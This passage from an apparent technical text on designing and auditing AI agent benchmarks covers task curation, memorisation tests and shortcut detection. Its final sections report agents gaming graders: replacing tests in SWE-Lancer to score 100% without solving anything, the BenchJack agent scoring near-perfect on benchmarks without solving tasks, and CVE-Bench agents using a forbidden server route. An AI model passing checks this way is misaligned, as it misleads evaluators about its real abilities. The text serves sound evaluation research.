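The proportional allocation is the best of the three for estimating average performance, and its raw pass rate needs no reweighting. But it has only 25 long tasks, and an agent that can do some long tasks might fail all of them. Putting the same number of tasks in each cell makes that very unlikely, and the estimate of the average is only slightly less precise. If the company only wanted to find the limit of the agent's ability, it should put even more of its tasks at the top level.

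The mostly medium allocation is best for ranking agents of about this ability. A proportional set would need about 260 tasks to provide as much information. But this advantage disappears as agents improve. Equal cells are more informative for the stronger agent, so a benchmark that has to last should spread its tasks more widely than one built to compare this year's agents.

Designers can also give hard tasks more weight in the score. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the five levels of an environment count for 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15 of its score, because the first levels are easy introductions. An agent that matches the human standard on the first two levels and fails the rest scores 20%, rather than the 40% it would get with equal weights. This weighting makes the score depend more on hard tasks, but it doesn't make the estimate of performance on those tasks more precise.

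### From draft tasks to a frozen set

ARC-AGI, a series of reasoning benchmarks from the ARC Prize Foundation, is a documented example of the later steps. In the first two versions, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, then apply it to a new grid. These are puzzles rather than agent tasks, but agent benchmarks can use the same checks.

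Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) made more tasks than they needed for *ARC-AGI-2* because testing extra ones on people cost little. In the tests, 407 people made 13,405 attempts at 1,848 test grids. The team kept a task only if at least two people solved at least part of it within two tries. Reviewers then compared the remaining tasks and resolved any overlap between two tasks that the same program would probably solve.

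The number of testers affects which hard tasks survive such a rule. If 20% of people can solve a task, at least two of ten testers will solve it 62% of the time, but at least two of five will solve it only 26% of the time. Designers who use few testers will therefore discard many sound but difficult tasks.

*ARC-AGI-3* tested each environment on ten people and revised any environment that failed. Completion rates for each level and replays showed where people got stuck. It also made its check for overlap more precise. Two environments were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. The finished benchmark has 135 environments, about a third as many as the 414 candidates that people tried.

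Testing also shows which drafts are in the wrong cell. Suppose the company wants 20 long database tasks and drafts 30. Four turn out to be unsolvable and 12 take less than an hour, leaving 14, so it has to write at least six more. If it made up the shortfall with shorter tasks instead, the set would again lean towards easy tasks. Difficulty predictors can help it choose which new drafts to test first.

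Freezing a test set means keeping its tasks, graders and limits unchanged under a version number. Any later correction should create a new version, and evaluators should use that version to rerun the agents they want to compare.

Work on harder tasks needs to start early, because a benchmark can take longer to build than models take to improve on it. Chollet and colleagues began developing ARC-AGI-2 in late 2021, and it came out in March 2025. The best models scored 3% in May 2025, but by February 2026 the system in Land's *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) had scored 72.9%.

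New tasks can also be too hard at first. When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, four leading models scored between 0.1% and 0.5%, a floor effect. Adding a new top level while keeping the existing ones avoids this problem. The tasks shared by both versions also let evaluators put old and new results on one scale.

### Generating tasks from tool sequences

Designers of customer service benchmarks usually write a customer's request first and then work out which tool calls it requires, so the variety of tool calls depends on the scenarios they happen to think of. In the corrected version of τ²-Bench, the 50 airline tasks have only 30 different sequences of tool calls.

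Keren and colleagues reverse this order with a method called TASTE, which first samples tool sequences and then writes a task for each. They used it to build the 278 tasks of τ^c-Bench for a total of $725.

TASTE starts with a simple statistical model that chooses each tool in a sequence on the basis of the previous two. A language model judges whether each sampled sequence could solve a realistic request, and the statistical model keeps separate counts for plausible and implausible sequences. The probability of choosing a tool is proportional to

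(S⁺ / S⁻)^T

Here S⁺ is how often the tool follows the previous two in plausible sequences, and S⁻ is how often it does so in implausible ones. A higher T makes the preference stronger. For example, changing a reservation after cancelling it occurs mostly in implausible sequences, so the model learns to avoid it. After 3,000 rounds, 86.7% of sequences were plausible, compared with 6.7% when the researchers chose tools at random.

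The next stage selects a varied subset. TASTE generates 2,000 sequences and sorts them into as many clusters as the original benchmark has tasks. The distance between two sequences is the lowest total weight of edits that turns one into the other. Adding or deleting a call has a weight of 1, as does replacing a tool that reads data with one that changes it, but replacing one flight search with another has a weight of only 0.33. TASTE then takes the most central plausible sequence from each cluster, so a large group of near-duplicates contributes only one task.

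A language model then turns each sequence into a task, with the necessary database records and instructions for the simulated customer. After automatic checks, a verifier agent attempts the task with hints, which are the correct tool calls in shuffled order with some details hidden. The agent has to get the missing details from the customer or the database. If it reaches the target state, the task is probably solvable.

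Keren and colleagues tested the verifier on original tasks whose validity they already knew. In retail, 97% of the tasks it passed were valid, but so were 77 of the 86 tasks it was tested on. These figures imply that it passed about two of the nine invalid tasks. If half of the generated drafts were invalid, the same error rates would leave about a fifth of the accepted tasks invalid. The true share is probably lower, because other checks remove some invalid drafts first and the verifier passed none of the eight invalid airline tasks. The researchers also inspected the 15 τ^c-Bench tasks that no agent solved and found all of them valid.

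Finally, TASTE makes each task harder without changing its tool sequence. In one airline task, the customer wants to reschedule a delayed flight from San Francisco to New York. In the basic version, the customer readily gives the reservation number. In the harder version, the customer withholds it and has two similar bookings, one to JFK and one to Newark. The customer also insists on paying with a card that isn't in the profile, claims a higher membership level and demands $150 in compensation instead of $50.

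### How much scores fell, and why

The table shows the percentage of tasks that three agents solved in the corrected τ²-Bench and in τ^c-Bench, with Gemini-3-Flash as the simulated customer.

| Agent | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 72 → 34 | 88 → 44 | 90 → 55 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57 → 49 | 92 → 59 | 55 → 44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72 → 64 | 67 → 54 | 81 → 72 |

The paper's summary overstates the drop in Gemini-3-Flash's scores, reporting a fall from 0.82–0.94 to 0.28–0.61. The 0.28 is the airline score when the agent must succeed in all three runs of a task, and the comparable score on the original tasks is 0.68. For single runs in the same settings, the new scores are 0.44–0.61, still a large fall.

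The new tasks also put Claude Sonnet 4.6 ahead of Gemini-3-Flash, which had been ahead on the original retail and telecom tasks. Gemini models wrote, verified and hardened the new tasks, which may have affected this comparison. The researchers chose a Gemini model for the hardening because its versions lowered success rates by 36% to 55%, while GPT-5.2's versions lowered them by 16% to 37%. They haven't tested how much the choice of model matters for the other steps.

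Coverage improved. All 278 tool sequences are different, and the number of distinct three-tool combinations in the airline tasks rose from 24 to 333. Part of that increase comes from length, since the average airline task now needs 11.4 tool calls instead of 2.8. But the share of tool combinations that are distinct, which doesn't automatically rise with length, also increased. Averaged over combinations of two to six tools, it rose from 37% to 78% for airline tasks, 39% to 65% for retail and 38% to 71% for telecom.

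Broader coverage by itself may not have made the tasks harder. Keren and colleagues also applied TASTE to AppWorld, a benchmark where agents write code to operate everyday apps. Gemini-3-Flash solved 75% of a sample of 24 original tasks, 84% of the new tasks before hardening and 50% afterwards. The other three agents solved 84% to 86% of the new tasks before hardening and 54% to 60% afterwards, so the hardening caused the drop, at least in AppWorld. In τ^c-Bench, task length probably contributed to the difficulty, since agents did 13 to 20 percentage points worse on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones.

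### Whether the added difficulty represents real work

Some of the added difficulty is realistic. Customers forget reservation numbers, misremember which card they used, and ask for refunds they aren't entitled to, so a script in which the customer supplies every detail on request is artificially easy.

But TASTE doesn't estimate how often these problems occur. It looks for ways to mislead the agent at each step that changes a record, so one conversation can contain several. Some of the tool sequences also seem contrived. In one retail task, the customer asks for the list of product categories three times, the last time pretending to have closed it by accident. The sampled sequence apparently included that call three times, so the scenario needed a reason for the repeats.

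A score on τ^c-Bench is therefore better evidence of how an agent handles difficult customers than of its average performance. To estimate the average, a company would need to know how common difficult requests are. If one request in ten were as hard as the hardened AppWorld tasks and the rest were like the basic versions, Gemini-3-Flash would succeed on about 81% of requests.

Designers could also use TASTE's pairs of tasks to find out which complications matter most. They could make one version of a basic task that only leaves out the reservation number and another that only adds a similar booking, then compare the results.

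### Labelling skills and sources of difficulty separately

*OmniaBench* (Shen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) labels every task by the skills it requires and by what makes it hard. The ten skills include planning, tool use and data analysis, and the eight sources of difficulty include ambiguous goals, conflicting information and requirements that emerge gradually. For example, two scheduling tasks may both need planning while only one contains conflicting records. With enough such pairs, evaluators could tell whether an agent plans badly in general or mainly struggles with conflicting information.

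A low average score on a skill doesn't show whether an agent is weak at that skill or struggles with a source of difficulty common in the tasks that require it. A task counts towards every skill it requires, so if planning tasks contain more conflicts than others, an agent that handles conflicts badly will get a low planning score. To separate these explanations, evaluators would need to compare tasks that require the same skills but differ in one source of difficulty. OmniaBench has 80 combinations of one skill and one source of difficulty. Its main evaluation set has 644 tasks, or about eight per combination if each task had one label of each kind. Tasks can have several labels, which increases the number per combination, but many combinations then share the same tasks.

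The benchmark also aims for wide subject coverage, with 354 narrow domains drawn from app stores, industry classifications and other sources. To choose the evaluation set from 1,431 tasks, Shen and colleagues took the multi-turn task with the longest reference chain of tool calls from each domain, then added 290 tasks of three other types. This covers every domain, but one multi-turn task isn't enough to measure how well an agent does in a domain. Choosing the longest chains probably also makes the set harder than typical work in those domains. Claude Sonnet 5 led with 58.5%, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 57.1%.

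The number of tasks of each type affects the ranking. GLM-5.2 solved 69% of the 200 single-turn tasks, more than any other model, but only 27% of the 60 tasks about scheduling, allocation and similar problems. It ranked third overall but would rank seventh if all four task types had equal weight. Neither rank is reliable, because the models' scores are close and the smallest type has only 30 tasks.

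### Running only the most informative tasks

Once a benchmark has results from several agents, evaluators can save money by running new agents on only some of its tasks. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) tested a simple rule of keeping only the tasks with pass rates between 30% and 70% among earlier agents. For an agent with a success rate in this range, each task provides at least 84% of the maximum possible information.

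The study covered Terminal-Bench 2.0 and seven other agent benchmarks. The rule didn't suit SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, because only four of its 65 tasks were in the range. On the other seven benchmarks, the rule removed 44% to 70% of the tasks. For the six with cost data, this would save about $450 of the roughly $720 it costs to run a typical agent.

To test the rule fairly, Ndzomga selected tasks without using the results of the agents being ranked. The average rank correlation with the full benchmark was 0.94, and the lowest was 0.87. Choosing the hardest tasks instead gave an average of 0.64, because most agents failed nearly all of them. Random subsets of the same size varied more, with a correlation as low as 0.54 on Online-Mind2Web. But on Terminal-Bench 2.0, random subsets matched the rule's average of 0.98.

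Some of this agreement is automatic, because the subset's tasks also count towards the full score. A high correlation can also hide errors among similar agents. When the new agents used unfamiliar scaffolds, the best selection methods put about 90% of pairs in the right order. The other 10% were probably mostly pairs of closely matched agents, which leaderboard readers most need help comparing.

The subset predicted the full score much less reliably. Ndzomga measured this by R², the share of the variation in agents' scores that the predictions explain. With the best selection methods, R² was 0.90 when predicting one new agent at a time, but 0.65 when predicting new agents with unfamiliar scaffolds.

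A subset of tasks can preserve the ranking of agents without preserving their scores. Suppose a benchmark has 40 easy, 40 medium and 20 hard tasks, and the subset contains only the medium ones.

| | Easy | Medium (the subset) | Hard | Full score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 95% | 60% | 10% | 64% |
| Agent B | 90% | 40% | 5% | 53% |
| Agent C | 95% | 60% | 60% | 74% |

The subset ranks A above B correctly, though it shows a gap of 20 points instead of 11. An analyst could use results from earlier agents like A and B to learn how to convert subset scores into full scores. But if C's new scaffold helps mainly with hard tasks, C and A would score the same on the subset, and the conversion would understate C's full score by 10 points.

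Ndzomga therefore recommends using the subset for rankings and running the full benchmark occasionally, especially after a large jump in ability. The approach also requires about five to ten agents to complete the full benchmark first, and closer to 15 for stable results.

Evaluators can also choose tasks for each agent as the evaluation proceeds. Ge and colleagues tested this on SWE-bench Verified with 30 agents. They first estimated each agent's ability from how its model had done with other scaffolds and its scaffold with other models. They then repeatedly chose the task with the highest p(1−p), where p is the agent's chance of success predicted from the current estimate. The starting estimate was as accurate as one from about ten random tasks. By about 40 tasks, random selection was as accurate as their method, so the method is useful mainly when evaluators can run only a few dozen tasks.

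### Matching public and private sets

Designers often publish some tasks for developers to practise on and keep others private for the official score. If an agent does much better on the public tasks, its developers may have tuned it to those tasks, or the public tasks may be easier. The gap is evidence of tuning only if both sets would be equally hard for an agent that had seen neither.

ARC-AGI-1 didn't meet this condition. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) describes the benchmark's public, semi-private and private evaluation tasks all as "hard", but Chollet and colleagues later reported that the public ones were generally easier than the private ones. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of research on the series, found that scores typically drop by 10% to 20% from public to private tasks, though only 13 of the 66 papers it covered reported both scores. For ARC-AGI-1, the greater difficulty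 of the private tasks may explain at least some of that drop.

For ARC-AGI-2, Chollet and colleagues calculated the share of people who fully solved each task. They then divided the tasks so that average human accuracy differed by at most one percentage point between the public, semi-private and private sets. ARC Prize expects an agent that isn't overfitted to have scores within one point of each other on these sets.

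Land measured 76.1% on the public set, compared with the official semi-private score of 72.9%. A single comparison can easily show a gap larger than these 3.2 points by chance. With 120 tasks in each set and a success rate of 50%, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 6.5 points. A restriction on data retention had also lowered accuracy in the semi-private run. The result gives no sign of overfitting, but it can't rule out a moderate amount.

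The human results are imprecise too. People made about seven attempts at each test grid, so the difference in average accuracy between two sets of 120 tasks has a standard error of roughly two points. The true difference in difficulty could be larger than one point. *arc agi 2 human baseline surpassed updated*, a LessWrong post, also points out that participants had 90 minutes and earned money for each correct answer, which encouraged them to skip hard tasks. That would make some tasks look harder than they are, though it should affect all the sets similarly.

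Test sets with the same average difficulty can still give different scores if the spread of difficulty differs. Suppose 75% of people solve each task in one set, while in another, 95% solve each task in one half and 55% solve each task in the other half. Average human accuracy is 75% on both sets, but an agent that solves only the tasks that at least 90% of people solve would score 0% on the first and 50% on the second. Designers can avoid this by assigning tasks to sets at random within each difficulty level. They should also check the match with several agents, since people and agents may find different tasks hard.

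*ARC-AGI-3* deliberately abandons matched public and private sets. It argues that if the sets are too similar, a developer can generate huge numbers of tasks like the public ones and train a model on them. The model would then do well on both sets without being better at unfamiliar problems, and no gap between the scores would reveal this. The 25 public environments are easier than the 110 private ones and mostly work differently, so the official leaderboard never reports public scores.

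Using unfamiliar tasks in the private set makes the private score better evidence of how an agent handles new kinds of problem, but the gap between public and private scores no longer measures overfitting. Designers who want both could keep one private set that matches the public tasks, to detect tuning to them, and another of unfamiliar tasks, to test how far the ability extends.

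## Tests for memorised solutions

A gap between an agent's scores on public and private tasks can show that the agent has memorised the public ones. But SWE-bench Verified has no private set, and the few private sets that researchers have studied saturated about as fast as public ones, so evaluators also need to test for memorisation directly.

### Three kinds of memory

An agent's model may have seen the exact task or its solution in training. OpenAI gave Gemini 3 Flash only the identifier of a SWE-bench Verified task, and the model wrote out the bug report and the fix, including the exact pattern that the new code uses to check usernames.

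A model's training data may also cover the codebase or website without including the task. One task from Django, a web framework, has tests that require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the instructions don't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning on this task mentioned that Django might have added the parameter around version 4.1, which the model could have learned from the public release notes. Such knowledge helps with much of the benchmark because, as Brand and Denain point out, nearly half the tasks come from Django and five projects supply more than 80%.

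Memory can also build up during the evaluation. Some agents write notes after each task and read them before the next, and files or database records left over from one run can affect a later one.

| What the agent remembers | Control |
|---|---|
| The exact task or its solution | New tasks from the same codebase or website, or rewritten versions of the old tasks |
| The codebase or website | New tasks from codebases or websites that the model hasn't seen, such as private ones |
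| Notes or leftovers from earlier tasks | A full reset before each task, and several different task orders |

Whether familiarity with a codebase is a problem depends on what the score is meant to predict. Knowing Django is part of an agent's ability to work on Django, but it makes the agent look more capable than it is if the score is meant to predict work on a company's private code.

### Withholding information the task needs

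If a model succeeds without information that a task seems to require, it has either remembered the information or guessed it. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave ten models a bug report and the project's name, but not the code. Each model had to name a file that needed changing. An answer counted as correct if it exactly matched the path of a file changed in the human fix.

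| Source of the tasks | Tasks | OpenAI's o3 | Average of ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 76% | 67% |
| Rest of the original SWE-bench | 200 | 69% | 64% |
| Mostly newer issues from the same projects | 217 | 59% | 50% |
| Seven other popular Python projects | 245 | 55% | 50% |

About a quarter of the bug reports mention the path of the right file. Among reports without file paths or import statements, o3 still scored 70% on SWE-bench Verified, 50% on the newer issues and 47% on the other projects.

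Liang and colleagues conclude that models remember both specific tasks and the benchmark's 12 projects. The averages support only the first conclusion. If models knew these projects unusually well, they should do better on new issues from those projects than on issues from other projects, but the two averages are the same. However, the paper's text gives a range of 50% to 68% for the newer issues, while its chart shows 43% to 59%.

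A second test gave similar results. The researchers deleted the functions that the human fix had changed and asked models to write them again from the bug report and the rest of the file. They measured what share of the model's five-token sequences also appeared in the human version. For Claude 4 Opus, the share was 34.9% on SWE-bench Verified, 18.2% on the newer issues and 13.9% on the other projects.

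Some of these gaps could have causes other than memorisation. OpenAI's annotators selected SWE-bench Verified for clear bug reports, which make the file easier to guess, but that can't explain why models also did well on the rest of the original SWE-bench. Newer versions of a project and large projects such as PyTorch may also have more files to choose from. The researchers compared the number of files for two other benchmarks, but not for the newer issues or the seven other projects.

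In a third test, models saw only the code just before each changed section and had to continue it. o3-mini had the lowest rate, reproducing at least one changed section word for word in 11.7% of tasks, and Claude 4 Opus had the highest, at 31.6%. The researchers ran this test only on SWE-bench Verified, so the results can't show how many of the reproduced sections were simply short and predictable.

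### Why OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and asked other developers to do the same, citing faulty tests and contamination.

The evidence of faulty tests came from the audit of 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required a particular implementation, such as a function named `get_annotation`, which the instructions do not mention. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the instructions. For example, one SymPy fix addressed three separate bugs, and the tests cover all three, but the instructions describe only one. Another 5.1% had other faults.

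Such tasks can also reveal memorisation, because an agent that has seen the fix knows the missing details. OpenAI first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had considered almost impossible. The audit's percentages imply that 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks are faulty, so an agent that solved only the other tasks would score at most 83.6%. Claude Opus 5 had solved about 96% of the benchmark by September 2026, so it must have solved at least 60 of the faulty tasks. It may have remembered the missing details or inferred them, as with the broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro.

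To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the task's identifier, description, fix and tests. GPT-5 had 15 turns to draw out details that it had not supplied, and it could change its approach after each answer. A judge model rated how much each answer revealed, and a second judge checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't given the solution away. People then reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

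All three models reproduced fixes or exact details of the instructions for some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, quoted a code comment verbatim. This is convincing evidence that the models had seen these tasks. But OpenAI didn't report how many tasks were affected, and a model that can recall a fix under persistent questioning may not use it in a normal run. The probes therefore don't measure how many points contamination added to any model's score.

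Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, estimated how common such recall is. They revealed each bug report piece by piece, and human experts checked whether the model's answers contained details it hadn't yet received. For every model tested, they found clear signs of leakage in more than 65% of tasks, and recall of the actual fix or tests in more than 18%. The higher figure includes cases where the model only named the right file or function, which it could sometimes have inferred. The researchers would need to repeat the procedure on tasks newer than the models to find out how often models infer the right location.

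OpenAI found fewer and milder cases of memorisation when it probed models on SWE-bench Pro, and no model reproduced a complete fix. These results were one reason it briefly recommended the benchmark.

Krsteski and Meyer suggest another way to find suspicious tasks, by looking for those that agents solve more often than their predicted difficulty implies. Since the predictions are weak, this is better for choosing tasks to inspect than for proving contamination.

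### Rewriting the tasks

If an agent relies on memory of a task, changing the task's appearance should lower its score even if the underlying problem stays the same. Chen and colleagues changed SWE-bench Verified in four ways:

1. They reworded the bug report, and a second language model checked that no requirement had disappeared.
2. They renamed the project's own files, classes and functions. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, might become `LedgerSuite` everywhere the agent looks. A translator converted the agent's commands back to the real names before running them.
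3. They changed the order of functions and classes within the files that the human fix affects.
4. They rewrote the code near the bug so that it looked different but did the same thing. They kept a rewrite only if the tests that had passed before still passed and the tests for the bug still failed.

The table shows the pass rates with each change separately and with all four together.

| Model | Original | Reworded | Renamed | Reordered | Rewritten code | All four |
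|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 44.6% | 37.2% | 43.0% | 43.4% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 46.8% | 40.4% | 43.4% | 44.6% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8% | 70.8% | 66.8% | 72.0% | 70.0% | 66.8% |

A fourth model, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, had the largest fall, from 56.7% to 42.3%. The researchers tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage. Memorisation would produce a larger fall on such tasks, but this model may also be more sensitive to the changes than the others. Comparing its results on these tasks with its results on other tasks would show which explanation is right.

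Renaming had the largest effect of any single change. On the fully altered tasks, agents used more than 80% of their extra steps to explore the code. In one Django task, an agent took 217 steps instead of 37 to reach the same fix.

These results can't separate memory of a task from familiarity with the codebase, because renaming disrupts both. Renaming can also make code harder to understand, even for someone who has never seen it. `QuerySet` hints at what the class does, while `LedgerSuite` is misleading.

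### Search agents without search

For agents that answer questions by searching the web, the simplest control is to turn off search. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) did this with BrowseComp, a set of questions that usually take a person hours of searching. Without any tools, MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of them correctly at least once in four attempts, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 20.4%. With search, they reached about 73% and 70%. Search added 28.5 points for MiniMax M2.5 and 49.4 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so their similar scores with search don't show that they are equally good at searching.

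An agent that can answer a question from memory might also have found the answer by searching. The gain from search is therefore a low estimate of how many questions the agent could answer by searching alone.

Success without search doesn't prove that the questions were in the training data either. *CMASS* (2026) tested an agent on a partly revised version of HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. The agent scored 89.7% without search and 94.6% with it. Its accuracy without search was higher than the share of questions left unchanged, so it must have answered some revised questions correctly. It could have used general knowledge and inference instead of remembering the original questions.

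### Telling memory from difficulty

Altered tasks may be harder than the originals, and newer tasks may be harder than older ones. GPT-5.4-mini solved 46.8% of SWE-bench Verified but only 17.3% of 110 tasks from SWE-rebench, a benchmark that keeps adding recent GitHub issues. All 110 were newer than the model, so it can't have seen them in training. But the gap of about 30 points is weak evidence of memorisation, because the new tasks could be harder. By contrast, Brand and Denain mention a model that did better on SWE-bench Multimodal issues newer than its training data, possibly because those issues were easier.

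A comparison group that can't benefit from the suspected memory helps to separate the two explanations. *LiveBrowseComp* wrote 335 new questions that depend on obscure facts from the previous 90 days. No model answered more than 2% of them without search. People then tried both the old and new questions, using only web search:

| | BrowseComp (older facts) | LiveBrowseComp (recent facts) |
|---|---|---|
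| People | 30% | 31% |
| Average of 11 agents | 64% | 36% |

If the new questions were harder, people should have done worse on them too. The effect of prior knowledge can be estimated as

(A_old − A_new) − (C_old − C_new)

where A is the agents' success rate and C is the comparison group's. Here it is 28 − (−1) = 29 percentage points. If people's success rate had instead fallen from 30% to 15%, difficulty could have explained much of the agents' fall.

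The estimate assumes that any difference in difficulty affects people and agents equally. It could be too high if, for example, the agents' search tools find recent, obscure pages less reliably than a person with a browser. The results for individual agents are mixed. MiniMax M2.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored within a point of each other on the old questions, but MiniMax M2.5, which had relied more on prior knowledge, scored 10 points lower on the new ones. But GLM 5.1 fell slightly more than MiniMax M2.5, even though it had answered only about half as many questions without search.

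An older model can also serve as the comparison group if its training ended before either set of tasks came out. If it scored lower on the new tasks than on the old ones, the drop would reflect difficulty. The model must be able to solve a reasonable share of the old tasks, or its score will have little room to fall.

Chen and colleagues used new tasks for their comparison instead. They applied all four changes to the SWE-rebench tasks, which GPT-5.4-mini could not have memorised:

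| GPT-5.4-mini | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (probably in training data) | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| SWE-rebench (newer than the model) | 17.3% | 17.3% |

If the changes made every task harder, the score on SWE-rebench should have fallen as well. The agent also took only 8% more steps on these tasks, compared with 76% more on SWE-bench Verified. Both results suggest that the agent had relied on familiar names and code.

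The identical scores are weaker evidence than they appear, because the agent solved only 19 of the 110 new tasks to begin with. If its score had fallen in the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified, it would have dropped by about four points, or four to five tasks, and chance could easily hide a drop that small. The researchers also tested only one model this way. Repeating the test with a stronger model and several hundred new tasks would be more convincing.

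### What a null result leaves open

A test can miss memorisation if it checks for the wrong kind. Rewording the bug reports didn't change the scores of GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.4-mini at all, but both scores fell when the names changed. An evaluator who had only reworded the reports could have concluded that neither model relied on memory.

A model that can't recite a fix may still remember which file to change. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a coding benchmark, compared agents' successful solutions with the reference solutions. On tasks where agents had to write tests, the two typically shared only about 10% of their added lines. The low overlap makes word-for-word copying unlikely, but an agent could still remember the approach and write it differently.

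A model may also need more work to reach a similar pass rate. When Chen and colleagues made all four changes, DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost only six points, but its average steps per task rose from 46 to 100. The limit was 250 steps, so a tighter one might have caused a much larger fall. Evaluators should therefore compare steps and tokens as well as scores.

*LiveBrowseComp* also let agents search a collection of documents from which it had removed everything that supported the right answers. The average success rate was 6.2%, compared with 26.1% when the same models had no search at all. The models evidently knew many of the answers but dropped them when they found only misleading documents or no support, so a low score in this test is poor evidence that a model lacks prior knowledge.

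Some developers remove tasks they suspect a model has memorised before calculating its score. According to *SWE Atlas*, Anthropic did this for three SWE-bench benchmarks when it released Claude Opus 4.7. A score that barely changes is reassuring only if the screening catches most of the memorised tasks. Developers can also block access to published fixes during a run. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), which repaired or retired 480 of the benchmark's 731 tasks, notes that its locked testing procedure prevents agents from looking up solutions but can't undo memorisation in training.

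### Memory carried from one task to the next

To test for carry-over between tasks, evaluators can run the same agent with and without its memory, restoring all files, databases and accounts before each task in both cases. If the agent keeps its memory, they should also repeat the evaluation with the tasks in several random orders, since what it learns depends on which tasks come first.

Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, tested GPT-5-mini on WebArena, a set of 812 web-browsing tasks. Without memory, the agent solved 54.8%. With ReasoningBank, which saves lessons from successes and failures, it solved 56.3% in the benchmark's usual order but only 49.8% in one of two shuffled orders. With three runs in each condition, the gain in the usual order was small enough to be due to chance.

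The usual order may have helped because it tends to put easier tasks first. In some parts of the benchmark, the agent without memory solved about 75% of the early tasks and less than 40% of the later ones. The notes were also sometimes wrong, and included advice to use programming interfaces when the agent could only use a browser. Carry-over can therefore make an agent look either more or less capable than it would be if it started each task afresh.

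Keeping memory between tasks can also make results less consistent, because an early mistake affects every later task. On WebArena's 180 GitLab tasks, the gap between the best and worst of three runs was 4.4 percentage points without memory and 7.8 with ReasoningBank. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) tried three orders of the same five learning episodes, and a different learning method came first each time.

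Whether to reset the agent's memory for the main score depends on how people will use the agent. If a company will let an agent keep notes for months and the notes help, a score without them could understate its performance. The company would still want to know whether the agent had learned anything beyond the tasks it had repeated.

*SEA-Eval* (2026) tests for memorisation by giving an agent the same task several times, followed by similar tasks. If the agent becomes more efficient only on the repeats, it has memorised that task. If it also becomes more efficient on the similar tasks, it may have learned a general strategy. Evaluators should also give the similar tasks to a fresh copy of the agent, to check whether those tasks are just easier.

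## Tests for shortcuts

An agent may pass a task without the intended ability by relying on memory, by doing nothing if the right outcome is that nothing changes, or by interfering with the grader. Evaluators can find many of these shortcuts by running trivial agents, altering the tasks and examining how real agents succeeded.

### Task validity and outcome validity

In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) define task validity as the condition that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the target ability, and outcome validity as the condition that the grader passes a run if and only if the agent solved the task. If either condition fails, scores can be too high or too low.

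In one τ-bench task, a customer asks for a refund on a flight. The agent should look up the ticket, find that it is non-refundable and refuse. The grader only checks that the database hasn't changed, so an agent that never replies also passes. This is a failure of task validity, because an agent can pass without knowing the airline's rules.

A SWE-bench Verified task from seaborn, a plotting library, lacks outcome validity. The function must handle missing values in either of its two inputs, but the test only covers rows where both values are missing. One agent's patch passed even though it raises an error when a value is missing from only one input.

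### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues turned these conditions into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. Ten checks cover the tasks, including whether the designers clear leftover data between runs and prevent the agent from accessing the answers. The outcome checks depend on the type of grader. For text answers, one check is whether an agent can pass by listing every possible answer. Another 13 checks cover reporting, including whether the designers publish confidence intervals and the scores of trivial agents.

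The assessor gives one point for each check the benchmark meets and averages the applicable checks in each part. Zhu and colleagues assessed ten benchmarks this way and ran experiments to measure the effect of the faults they found. Seven had faults in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in reporting.

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Some tasks require no change to the database | An agent that does nothing scores 38% |
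| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming) | Agents can replace the tests | An agent can score 100% without solving anything |
| KernelBench (programs for graphics chips) | Test inputs vary too little | 31 points too high |
| WebArena | The grader ignores extra text and accepts some empty replies | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
| OSWorld, browser tasks | Websites changed after the designers wrote the checks | 28 points too low |

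The do-nothing agent scored higher on the airline tasks than an agent based on GPT-4o, which scored 35%. In OSWorld, website changes broke 13 of the 46 browser tasks (28%). The resulting score is probably at most 28 points too low, because an error that large would require that the agent deserved to pass all 13.

The checklist's averages can hide serious faults. SWE-Lancer met eight of the ten task checks, although an agent could get a perfect score without doing any of the work. Assessors can also miss faults. They judged that SWE-bench Verified met all ten task checks, including one for vulnerabilities. The following year, *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced BenchJack, an AI agent that searches benchmarks for ways to score without solving tasks. BenchJack achieved near-perfect scores on nine of ten benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified.

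Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can attack vulnerable web applications. For one type of attack, the grader looked for a certain command in a log without checking that the command had run. This flaw had raised scores by 32.5 percentage points. In trial runs, agents succeeded suspiciously often at another type of attack. They could directly contact a server that only the attacked application was supposed to reach. Blocking this route lowered success rates by 10%.

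### Repairs since the audit

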